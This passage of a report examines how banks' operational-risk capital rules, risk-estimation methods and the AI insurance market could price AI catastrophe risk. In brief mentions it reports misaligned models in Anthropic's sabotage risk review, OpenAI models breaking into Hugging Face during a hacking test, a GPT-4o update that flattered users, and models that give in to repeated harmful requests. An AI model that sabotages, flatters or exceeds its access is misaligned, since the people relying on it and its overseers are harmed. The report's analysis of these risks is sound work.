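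This method uses other banks' losses to simulate losses for a bank that has no loss history of its own. It would not help with a kind of loss that nobody in the industry has had, because each simulated loss is one that some bank has already suffered, adjusted for size. Several of these losses can still add up to a total larger than any on record.

### A charge for size and past losses

The Committee completed the replacement in 2017. The calculation starts from the business indicator, which measures the volume of a bank's business from its interest, fees, trading results and other items in its accounts, averaged over three years. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12%, the next €29 billion by 15% and anything above that by 18%, then adds the results to get the business indicator component, or BIC. In the Committee's example, a bank with a business indicator of €35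 billion has a BIC of €5.37 billion.

The second part depends on the bank's past. The loss component, or LC, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the previous ten years. The two give the internal loss multiplier:

Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The required capital is the BIC times the multiplier.

| LC divided by BIC | Multiplier |
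|---|---|
| 0 (no losses in ten years) | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.08 |

A record with no losses thus reduces the charge by 46%. But ten years without losses provide as little evidence about rare disasters here as they would for the launch. The Committee does treat a clean record differently from a missing one. A bank with less than five years of good data must normally hold capital equal to the full BIC.

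Suppose the bank in the Committee's example had no losses for ten years and then lost €10 billion. Its capital requirement would be lowest just before the loss, at €2.9 billion. After the loss, its average yearly loss over ten years is €1 billion, its LC is €15 billion and its multiplier is 1.38, so the requirement rises to €7.4 billion. Ten years later the loss drops out of the average, and the requirement falls back to €2.9 billion if nothing else has happened.

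The Committee allows regulators to leave past losses out of the calculation, and many have chosen to. According to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association that collects banks' operational loss data, the European Union and Australia set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, and Britain will do the same from January 2027. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses, and India has issued rules that do so for its larger banks. According to ORX's summary, the British regulator reasons that rare and severe events differ too much from one another to predict the next one, and that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes.

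However, a 2023 study by Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis of the Federal Reserve, which Bailey cites, found that a bank's past losses help predict its future ones even after accounting for many of its financial characteristics. Past losses probably reflect the quality of a bank's controls, which outsiders cannot easily see. The number of past losses was generally a better predictor than their size. This supports using loss records for ordinary failures, which are numerous, but it helps little with a disaster that has happened once or never.

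The United States has not finished its version. The largest American banks currently calculate their capital twice, once with internal models and once without, according to a memo to the Federal Reserve's board by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*. In March 2026 regulators proposed a single calculation that would end the use of internal models for operational risk. A 2023 proposal had included the loss multiplier but never let it fall below 1, so a bank's loss record could raise its charge but not reduce it. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that regulators have now dropped the multiplier, so the charge would equal the BIC.

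Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026, that she expected the board to vote on the final rules by the end of the month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman: Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026). Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has doubts about even the simpler method. He said in March that he remained skeptical that regulators can measure operational risk accurately with a complex formula, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

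With the multiplier at 1, two banks with the same business indicator hold the same capital for operational risk, even if one has let an untested AI system run its payments. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would not reduce that requirement. The rule makes banks hold capital against operational failures in general, but the amount no longer depends on the risk of any particular failure.

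### The cliff at 99.9%

A developer that wanted such a price could apply the older standard to the hypothetical launch, which has a 0.1% yearly chance of costing the developer $10 billion. That chance is exactly at the edge of the 99.9th percentile. If it were 0.09%, the developer would lose nothing in 99.91% of years, so the loss at the 99.9th percentile and the required capital would both be zero. At 0.11%, the required capital would be the full $10 billion, but nobody could tell a 0.09% chance from a 0.11% chance for a new AI model.

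The cliff also lets a firm hide risk by dividing it up. Suppose that each of a bank's 56 combinations of business line and event type had an independent 0.09% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss and no other risk. Each combination would need no capital, so adding up their requirements would give a total of zero. But the bank would have a 4.9% chance of losing at least $10 billion each year.

Expected shortfall removes the cliff because it is the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, rather than the loss at which those cases begin. If the launch has a 0.09% chance of disaster, nine-tenths of the worst 0.1% of years bring a $10 billion loss and the rest bring none, so the average is $9 billion. The US proposal of March 2026 would introduce expected shortfall for losses on banks' trading, where models can be tested against daily prices.

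The last column below uses the same 10% cost of capital as before.

| Yearly chance of losing $10 billion | Capital at the 99.9th percentile | Expected shortfall | Yearly cost of the expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 0.05% | 0 | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 0.09% | 0 | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 0.11% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

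With expected shortfall, a safeguard that reduces the chance of the loss from 0.1% to 0.05% saves $500 million a year, which gives the developer a strong reason to pay for it. A safeguard that reduces the chance from 1% to 0.5% saves no capital, because the worst 0.1% of years are equally bad with or without it. The developer would still have to count the reduction in expected loss separately.

Expected shortfall has two other weaknesses. It is infinite for losses with an infinite average, though the developer's $10 billion limit prevents that here. It also can't be calculated without a probability, so a developer that knows only that the chance is between 0.01% and 0.1% can narrow its capital requirement only to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

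### Charging the business that takes the risk

Capital held at a bank's headquarters does not affect a decision further down unless somebody charges for it. Banks do this with a measure called risk-adjusted return on capital, or RAROC:

RAROC = (revenue − costs − expected loss) / risk capital

A business line whose risk-adjusted return on capital (RAROC) is below the hurdle rate earns less than the cost of its capital. GlobalCapital's *Quantifying Operational Risk* points out that capital charges can affect a trading unit's profits and its employees' pay, which gives the employees a personal reason to care about a loss that may never happen.

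The launch earns $90 million a year after subtracting the developer's own expected loss of $10 million. With $10 billion of capital, its RAROC is 0.9%, far below a hurdle rate of 10%, so a bank's committee would turn it down. If the same committee used the 99.9th percentile and a probability of 0.09%, the launch would need no capital and the committee would approve it.

With expected shortfall, the calculation also gives a safety target. The launch would earn its 10% if the yearly chance of disaster were about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the current chance. Engineers can work toward that target, but showing that a model has met it is a separate problem.

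The hardest part is deciding how much capital belongs to each business. In *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms* (1993), Robert Merton and André Perold argued that a firm should measure how much its total capital requirement would change if it added or dropped a business. Suppose a company needs $3 billion for its existing business alone, $10 billion for a launch alone, and only $11 billion for both, because their worst years will seldom coincide. The launch adds $8 billion and the existing business adds $1 billion. The remaining $2 billion can't be attributed to either one. If headquarters divides the full $11 billion between them, at least one will be charged for more capital than it adds and will look less profitable than it is.

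Kenneth Froot and Jeremy Stein argued in *Risk Management, Capital Budgeting, and Capital Structure Policy for Financial Institutions* (1998) that a bank should demand a higher return from projects that tend to lose money when the rest of the bank does, if it cannot pass that risk on to the market. Their reason was that raising outside money is expensive for a bank after large losses. A developer whose products all run on the same model should therefore require a higher return from a new product than a company with unrelated businesses would, because a serious fault in the model could stop all the developer's income at once.

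### AI failures as operational losses

Bank capital rules apply to banks that use AI, but not to AI developers. The failures of an AI system already fit into several event types in the Basel Committee's classification of losses. The shares below come from the Federal Reserve and cover 2000 to 2022. The AI failures are illustrations.

| Type of event | Share of past losses | An AI failure that would belong there |
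|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 72.5% | A chatbot recommends unsuitable investments |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 14.8% | An agent sends payments to the wrong accounts |
| External fraud | 4.9% | Criminals use an AI system to break into the bank |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 3.0% | A hiring model discriminates against applicants |
| Business disruption and system failures | 1.3% | The provider of the bank's model has an outage |

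A bank that sorted its AI losses this way would have trouble seeing them as one risk, even though a single faulty model could cause most of them. The small share of losses from system failures is not very reassuring either, because few banks depended on an outside AI model when those losses occurred. The Federal Reserve notes that the CrowdStrike failure hit firms across the country at once, for reasons unrelated to the economy.

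Bailey has suggested a way to notice such risks before they cause losses. Supervisors would collect standard facts about how each bank operates, such as unresolved audit findings, near misses, resilience test results, and how much the bank relies on particular technologies or suppliers. They would then check whether these facts predict later losses better than the bank's size and loss record do. Bailey proposes this as a pilot study and would not use the results to set a bank's capital.

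## Can the probability and cost of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

A company that wants to estimate the chance and cost of an AI catastrophe lacks even the kind of loss records that banks put into their models. It can study smaller AI incidents, test its own system, break an imagined disaster into steps, ask experts, or rely on a developer's argument that the risk is low. These methods all work better for small, frequent failures than for disasters.

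### Incident records

An incident database collects reports of AI failures, mostly from the news and the courts. To calculate an expected loss from these reports, an analyst needs to know how many incidents happened, how much AI was used over the same period, and how much each incident cost.

Public databases rarely if ever give exact dollar figures for the cost of AI failures, according to Trout and colleagues. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and others take months or years. AI agents also tend to fail in ways that are hard to notice. An agent may keep producing wrong results that look right, so the business may not know it has lost anything. Companies have detailed logs of their own failures, but little reason to publish a near miss that could hurt their reputation or help someone sue them. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents for high-risk uses, but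 much of that information will go only to regulators.

The number of AI incidents means little without a measure of AI usage. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, built an index of incidents and an index of usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

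Over the same years, the worst incidents became more expensive. The refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented involved little money. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also begun to file wrongful-death suits against AI companies. If failures become rarer per use while the worst ones become more expensive, losses may be turning heavy-tailed.

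Insurers can fill some of the gaps with older claims. A company whose chatbot reproduces a copyrighted text faces much the same damages as one whose employee does so, and insurers have decades of cases involving employees. They have no comparable claims for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

Near misses are the most useful data a database could add for estimating the risk of catastrophe. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting them, and Trout and colleagues want an American government body to set up a similar one for AI. A good collection of near misses would show how often disasters begin, but it could not show how often they run their full course until some had done so.

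### Tests in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use tests of AI systems to make up for missing claims data. At the center of their pricing formula is an expected loss:

Expected loss = severity × probability × usage

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure per use, and usage is the number of uses. The full formula adjusts for the system's design, the industry and accumulation risk, and adds a profit margin.

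An insurer can estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks and count its failures. It can estimate severity from incident data and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. It can measure usage directly, for example by counting the requests a business sends to its model provider.

Suppose an airline's chatbot handles a million conversations a year. In a test of 100,000 simulated conversations, it makes ten false promises that the airline would have to honor, at an average cost of $500. The expected loss is $500 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or $50,000 a year. With only ten failures, the estimate is imprecise, but the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 per 100,000, which puts the expected loss between about $25,000 and $90,000. An insurer can set a premium from that range, and the first year's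 claims will show whether the test was realistic.

Unlike past claims, this approach measures the current version of the system the customer uses. Even two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates.

Testing cannot measure the chance of disaster from the invented launch. If the developer's model handles a billion conversations a year, any of which could start the disaster, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means a chance of about one in a trillion per conversation. A test of a million conversations would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including one that starts the disaster. Even a test as large as a full year of real use would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

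Red teamers search for a model's worst behavior instead of sampling its ordinary behavior. This makes them more likely to find dangerous failures, but their results don't show how often those failures would occur. If red teamers get dangerous instructions out of a model after three weeks of trying, the developer learns that it is possible, but not how many people will try as hard, how many of them want to hurt anyone, or how many could carry out the instructions. Those numbers depend on the world outside the model, which red teaming doesn't measure.

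Trout and colleagues also expect red teaming to set an upper bound on severity, which is reasonable when something else limits the damage. If a customer-service agent can refund no more than $200 without a manager's approval, testers can check whether the limit holds. For a general-purpose model, the worst result testers find is only a lower bound, because someone with more time or a better idea may find something worse. Trout and colleagues note that a model that refuses a harmful request at first often complies by the tenth message.

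Sampling also works best when failures are independent. Tests could miss a hidden fault triggered by one unusual input until that input reaches thousands of businesses on the same day. Trout and colleagues say that this kind of risk, called accumulation risk, is the most uncertain part of their formula and the part where traditional actuarial methods help least. They designed the formula mainly for companies that build on or deploy other firms' models, and expect it to help only slightly with catastrophes.

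### Building a disaster from its steps

Engineers in other industries have long estimated the risk of accidents they have never seen by breaking each accident into smaller events and estimating those. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes two of their methods. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a single failure and follows what could happen next, with a probability at each branch. The Rasmussen Report on reactor accidents used both.

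In a simple fault tree for the launch, a disaster might require three things to happen: someone gets past the model's safeguards, they have the means to use what it provides, and nobody stops the attack in time. If each has a 10% chance in a given year and they are independent, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Small uncertainties about each step combine into a large uncertainty about the chance of disaster. If the chance of failure at each of the three steps could be anywhere between 5% and 20%, the chance of disaster lies between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 125. At $50 billion per disaster, the expected harm is then between about $6 million and $400 million a year. The launch earns $100 million, so it could be a good project or a terrible one. The failures also may not be independent. If the same kind of attacker tends to succeed at all three steps, the chance of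 disaster could be as high as 1 in 10.

The most detailed published attempt to quantify AI risk concerns cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, following the steps in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They first estimated the yearly harm without AI, then how much AI would change each part of that estimate.

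One of their scenarios is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, where criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. The estimate without AI has four parts:

| Part of the estimate | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | – |
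| Cost to the victim of a successful attack | about $0.8 million | – |

Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year.

Each of these inputs is an estimate. To get the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal partners of ransomware operators and multiplied by a series of assumed shares. For the number of attempts, they had one estimate of 150 based on how much work a group can do, one of 350 based on past successes, and one of 400 based on how often a group would need to get paid. They chose 200. The success rate is the product of nine separate probabilities. If each were 10% too high, the estimated success rate would be more than twice the true one.

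They could at least check the total. If other criminals earned about as much per person as these groups, ransoms worldwide would come to roughly $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. That is fairly close for a chain of guesses, but the check was possible only because ransomware has a record of past losses.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of tasks that test hacking skills. They asked how each part of the estimate would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone. For the full set of nine scenarios, the team used a language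 model playing five different experts. A computer then drew random values from the stated ranges 100,000 times and calculated the yearly harm each time.

These are the results for the ransomware scenario, using the simulated experts:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
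| A system that solves all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the earlier $102 million are different kinds of estimate, so the small gap between them doesn't show that AI makes almost no difference. The earlier figure is the product of four best guesses, while the later one is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Neither is the right number for an investment decision, because expected loss is an average. The highest 5% of the draws alone add at least $87 million to that average.

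The top of the range is almost 200 times the bottom, even though this is a common crime with years of data. The human experts' answers were even further apart. They expected AI to increase the harm far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of October 2025 reduced the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Another cause was that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the original estimate's, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

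The range in the table describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm, so $1.75 billion is a high estimate for an average year, not an estimate for a terrible one. Murray and colleagues did not model extreme losses separately. They expect the damage per attack to be heavy-tailed and think people struggle to estimate such extremes by intuition. Their method also cannot handle a completely new kind of attack. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and see more value in comparing risks and finding out exactly where experts disagree.

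The model estimates harm from all attackers using any AI, but a frontier developer needs to know how much harm its own launch would add. The launch might add little if criminals could use a competitor's AI instead, but it might account for most of the increase in harm if it offered them something new.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that experts disagree about which steps would lead to an AI catastrophe, as well as about the numbers. A scenario tree that omits the real path doesn't estimate the risk from that path, however precise its result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is very little evidence on how well safeguards for frontier AI work. This makes it hard to say what a safeguard is worth, even for a firm that accepts an estimate of the risk without it.

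### Asking experts directly

Researchers can also ask experts for the final probability directly, without estimating each step. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts considered 24 areas of AI risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more in 18 of the 24 areas if current trends continued. If governments and companies took practical precautions, they still put the chance above 5% in every area, and above 10% in several, including weapons and cyberattacks.

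Taken literally, these numbers imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2031 if the 18 areas are independent. If the areas all describe the same event, the chance could be as low as 10%. The true figure must lie somewhere in between, but a company that wanted one overall probability would have to decide how much the areas overlap.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 21 times the chance in the launch example. But that 2.1% covers all AI worldwide in one area of risk, and the survey does not divide it among companies. Its threshold also does not specify the cost, since a loss of $101 billion and one of $10 trillion each count as one catastrophe. Some of the areas, such as inequality and unemployment, involve harms that a firm could not count as a loss from one launch.

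A 2023 survey asked AI researchers another common question, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The answer is even harder to use in a budget because the question has no time limit, so nobody can turn the probability into a yearly cost. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports language models' answers to the same question. Those answers add little independent evidence because the models learned from text that includes people's published estimates.

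Disagreement among experts can matter more than their typical estimate. Suppose a developer asks ten experts for the yearly chance that its launch causes a disaster. Nine say 1 in 10,000 and one says 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 10,000, which gives an expected harm of $5 million a year. The mean is about 1 in 900, which gives $55 million, almost all of it due to the one higher estimate. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected loss if all ten experts deserve equal weight. But managers can easily find reasons to use the median if they want the launch approved, or seek out another pessimistic expert if they oppose it.

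For everyday forecasts, a company can check who was right and give that person more weight next time, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

### Developers' own verdicts

Some developers publish assessments of whether their models could cause a catastrophe. They have the best information, including test results and training details that outsiders cannot see, but they usually state their conclusions in words rather than numbers.

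*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from misalignment in the models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had in use in the summer of 2025. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report concluded that the risk of such a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 report made a similar argument about models that automate AI research, according to a review by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

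A probability described only as "very low" is hard to budget for, because it could reasonably mean 1 in 100 a year or 1 in a million. For a disaster that costs $50 billion, the first is an expected harm of $500 million a year and the second is $50,000. A developer may be right not to choose a number, since a made-up one would add nothing to the evidence, but without one its finance department cannot deduct the expected harm from its cash flow.

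The verdicts have at least had outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR access to material withheld from the public. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

A clearly presented report can still be poor evidence for its conclusion. If a developer would have called the risk "low" whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, the word should hardly change anyone's estimate. The report's value as evidence depends on whether the developer's methods would have detected a higher risk, which people who read only the public version may be unable to judge. The conclusion also covers only the models the developer assessed, and newer ones soon replace them.

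### How quickly estimates go out of date

Insurers can correct a storm model for changes in the climate and the housing stock because these changes happen over decades. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year insurance policy. An incident from three years ago would then involve systems that could handle tasks only about a five-hundredth as long as those today's systems can handle.

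The ransomware study shows how quickly the assumptions behind an estimate can become outdated. Its estimates for "current" AI date from October 2025. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts reasoned that AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated break-ins. That assumption held only until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

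Old data can also make AI look more dangerous than it is, because developers fix known faults and users learn what a system is bad at. The number of incidents per use seems to have fallen. An insurer relying on 2023 figures might charge too much to cover a chatbot's ordinary mistakes and too little to cover a cyberattack.

Murray and colleagues tied their estimates to test scores instead of dates to try to make them last longer. When a new model solves harder tasks, a user can look up the estimate for that level. This design is sensible, but it stops working once a model solves all the tasks, because there is no estimate beyond the hardest one. The Cybench scores that they cite rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to between 55% and 60% by October 2025.

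Repeated testing is the other remedy, and Trout and colleagues recommend it as often as every quarter. This works well for slow changes, but a provider can change a model overnight. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Quarterly testing could have missed that version entirely.

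### What a firm can estimate today

Insurers normally want to be able to assess the probability and severity of a loss before they cover it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) lists this as one of six conditions for insuring a risk, along with independent losses and a limit on the largest loss. AI losses differ greatly in how well they meet this condition. The last column below is a rough judgment based on the evidence above.

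| Loss | Basis for an estimate | How good the estimate can be |
|---|---|---|
| False promises, wrong payments, leaked records | Tests, claims, the cost of similar human errors | Within a factor of two or three |
| More ransomware and fraud with AI's help | Crime data and expert judgment | Could be ten or twenty times too high or too low |
| Failure of a major model provider | Usage data and past computer outages | Rough for cost, poor for probability |
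| Mass-casualty weapon, loss of control over an AI system | Disputed scenarios and opinion | Too uncertain to use in a budget |

In the third row, the cost is much easier to estimate than the probability. An analyst who knows which businesses depend on a provider, and what they earn in a day, can calculate what a three-day outage would cost them. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 is a useful comparison. Trout and colleagues put its total US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made a similar distinction to the *Financial Times*, in remarks that Leung and colleagues cite. He said insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but they cannot readily price a provider's mistake that hits many of their customers at once.

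In the fourth row, even the cost is uncertain by orders of magnitude. An AI-assisted biological attack might end with a small outbreak, or it might resemble COVID-19, which cost the United States about $20 trillion by the estimate that Trout and colleagues use. That is 400 times the $50 billion in the launch example. With a range this wide, a company that knew the probability exactly would still not know its expected loss.

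Most deployers can therefore estimate much of what AI is likely to cost them directly, because their typical losses are in the first row. A frontier developer can do the same for its own billing errors and customer complaints. But whether its launch is worthwhile depends on the loss in the last row, and better tests of ordinary failures will not allow the developer to estimate that loss directly.

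## Which AI risks will insurers cover, and at what price?

Insurers are generally more willing to cover AI losses that have better estimates. As of December 2026, a business can buy up to about $25 million or $50 million of cover for its chatbot's false statements or its AI agent's mistakes. Even the largest AI developers have found little cover for losses in the billions. Most businesses still rely on older policies written without AI in mind, and insurers have begun to rewrite them.

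### Silent coverage

Under a general liability policy, an insurer pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or harms their reputation. Such a policy can cover harm caused by AI without mentioning AI, which is called silent coverage. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure the customer, the insurer would normally have to pay, even if neither the insurer nor the shop had chatbots in mind when they signed.

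The broker Lockton Re stated in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, quotes this statement and adds an estimate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. AIUC sells explicit AI coverage and so has an interest in a high figure, but Lockton Re's statement also suggests that the share is high.

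A single word can determine whether an insurer has to pay under a silent policy. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Security officers who reviewed the episode advised companies to check how their cyber policies define "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer might not have to pay for what a rogue AI agent does. Leung and colleagues describe a similar dispute in crime insurance, over whether an AI-generated message counts as "direct" communication. That could decide who pays when a faked executive tricks an employee into wiring money.

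Silent coverage also distorts investment decisions. Suppose a business expects an AI system to cause $50,000 a year in injury claims, and its insurer pays them without raising the premium. The business can ignore the $50,000 when deciding whether to adopt the system, because the claims don't reduce its profits. If the insurer then excludes AI, the business has to include the $50,000 in its projected cash flows, even though the system is no more dangerous than before.

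### The exclusions of 2026

Many American insurers build their policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of Verisk. On January 1, 2026, ISO's exclusions for generative AI took effect. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three forms:

| Form | Harm from generative AI that the insurer no longer covers |
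|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

A physical catastrophe mainly causes injury and property damage. According to CSIS, businesses can still get cover for such harm from AI defects through general and product liability policies. An insurer that adopts the broadest exclusion form therefore removes the cover most relevant to a disaster, along with cover for many small accidents.

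More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, by CSIS's count. State regulators approved over 80% of such requests, according to The Information's April 2026 article *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays that Travelers also applied and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

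The 80% figure is good evidence that regulators rarely object to exclusions, but weak evidence of how much cover insurers have withdrawn, because it is a share of requests rather than of policies or customers. A large insurer can file through several subsidiaries and in many states, and approval allows it to add an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG got approval but said it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody yet knew how broad each insurer's exclusions would be or which policies would contain them; businesses will find out as they renew their policies.

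Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley introduced an AI exclusion for several specialty kinds of liability insurance. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes it as the first "absolute" AI exclusion. It removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could trigger it just by alleging that AI was involved. Leung and colleagues checked 55 kinds of AI threat against public descriptions of insurance products and found that a Berkley form clearly excludes 39 of them. They found that the ISO forms clearly exclude only three, though they warn that a court could read the ISO forms much more broadly. In July, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

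Other insurers cover AI losses but cap how much they will pay for them. A hypothetical company with $10 million of cyber cover might be able to claim only $500,000 of it for AI losses. The cap is easy to miss because the policy does cover AI.

A 2025 chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight common types of business insurance. In the chart, which adapts work by the broker Aon, cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. The share of AI losses without any cover must be well below the 80% of combinations that are excluded, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. Some combinations also pair a risk with a policy that isn't meant to cover it, such as a patent dispute with a policy against discrimination claims.

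### What specialists sell

Affirmative coverage names AI losses and sets terms for them. The main products differ mostly in what has to happen before the insurer pays.

| Seller | What it insures | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | The performance of a particular AI system | Accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target |
| Armilla (since April 2025) | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation | The customer faces a loss or claim from a covered failure |
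| AIUC (since July 2025) | Failures of AI agents, including data leaks and copyright infringement | An agent's failure leads to a covered loss |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Someone makes a claim while the policy is in force |
| CFC (June 2026) | AI losses within seven existing product lines | The loss falls under the terms of that line |

Munich Re's product is the most unusual. If a software company promises customers that its fraud detector will miss no more than 2% of fraudulent payments, for example, and the detector misses 4%, Munich Re covers the compensation the company owes them. Both sides can measure the error rate, so there is little to argue about. But the product covers only failures that somebody thought to measure in advance.

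Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's of London insurers Chaucer and Axis, offers up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its policy to an audit against its own standard. CSIS puts the top of the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million. Larger insurers sell narrower additions to existing policies. For example, an addition AXA XL introduced in October 2024 covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect how a customer built its own model, but a ChatGPT customer knows little more about the model than the insurer does.

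Leung and colleagues looked at 26 products, standard policies and exclusions. Of the positions on threats they found in the public descriptions, 53% were affirmative, 28% silent and 20% excluded. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Geneva Association's chart, which they seem to contradict. The chart covers only ordinary business insurance, while more than half of the 26 items are products or additions designed for AI. Leung and colleagues also treat their affirmative count as an upper limit. They relied largely on marketing material, but what an insurer pays depends on the contract.

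The available cover does not match the incidents people report. In a companion study that Leung and colleagues cite, seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but a set of 3,054 public incidents contained no case of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Part of the mismatch must come from how incidents are reported, since a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news. But drift is also convenient to insure because it is easy to test for and unlikely to cause a sudden, ruinous loss. Insurers may be choosing risks they can measure over those that worry their customers most.

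### What a premium could reveal about the tail

Coverage limits are easier to find than premiums. The catalog by Leung and colleagues gives limits for some products but no premiums. If both were public, anyone could calculate the rate on line (the premium divided by the limit), which resembles the spread on a catastrophe bond.

A hypothetical policy with a $25 million limit and a $500,000 premium has a rate on line of 2%. If the insurer expects the premium to cover its claims, it must think the customer has at most a 2% chance of using up the whole limit in a year. If it expects claims to take up about 50% of the premium, which is the usual loss ratio, that maximum falls to 1%. But the insurer might instead expect $250,000 of small claims every year and almost no chance of a large one, and the rate on line would be the same. The rate on line alone therefore gives only an upper bound on the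 insurer's estimate of the chance of a full loss.

The premium for a policy with a payout limit does not reflect losses above that limit. If a $25 million disaster and a $50 billion disaster both exceed the limit, the insurer pays the same amount for either, so it has no reason to find out which is more likely.

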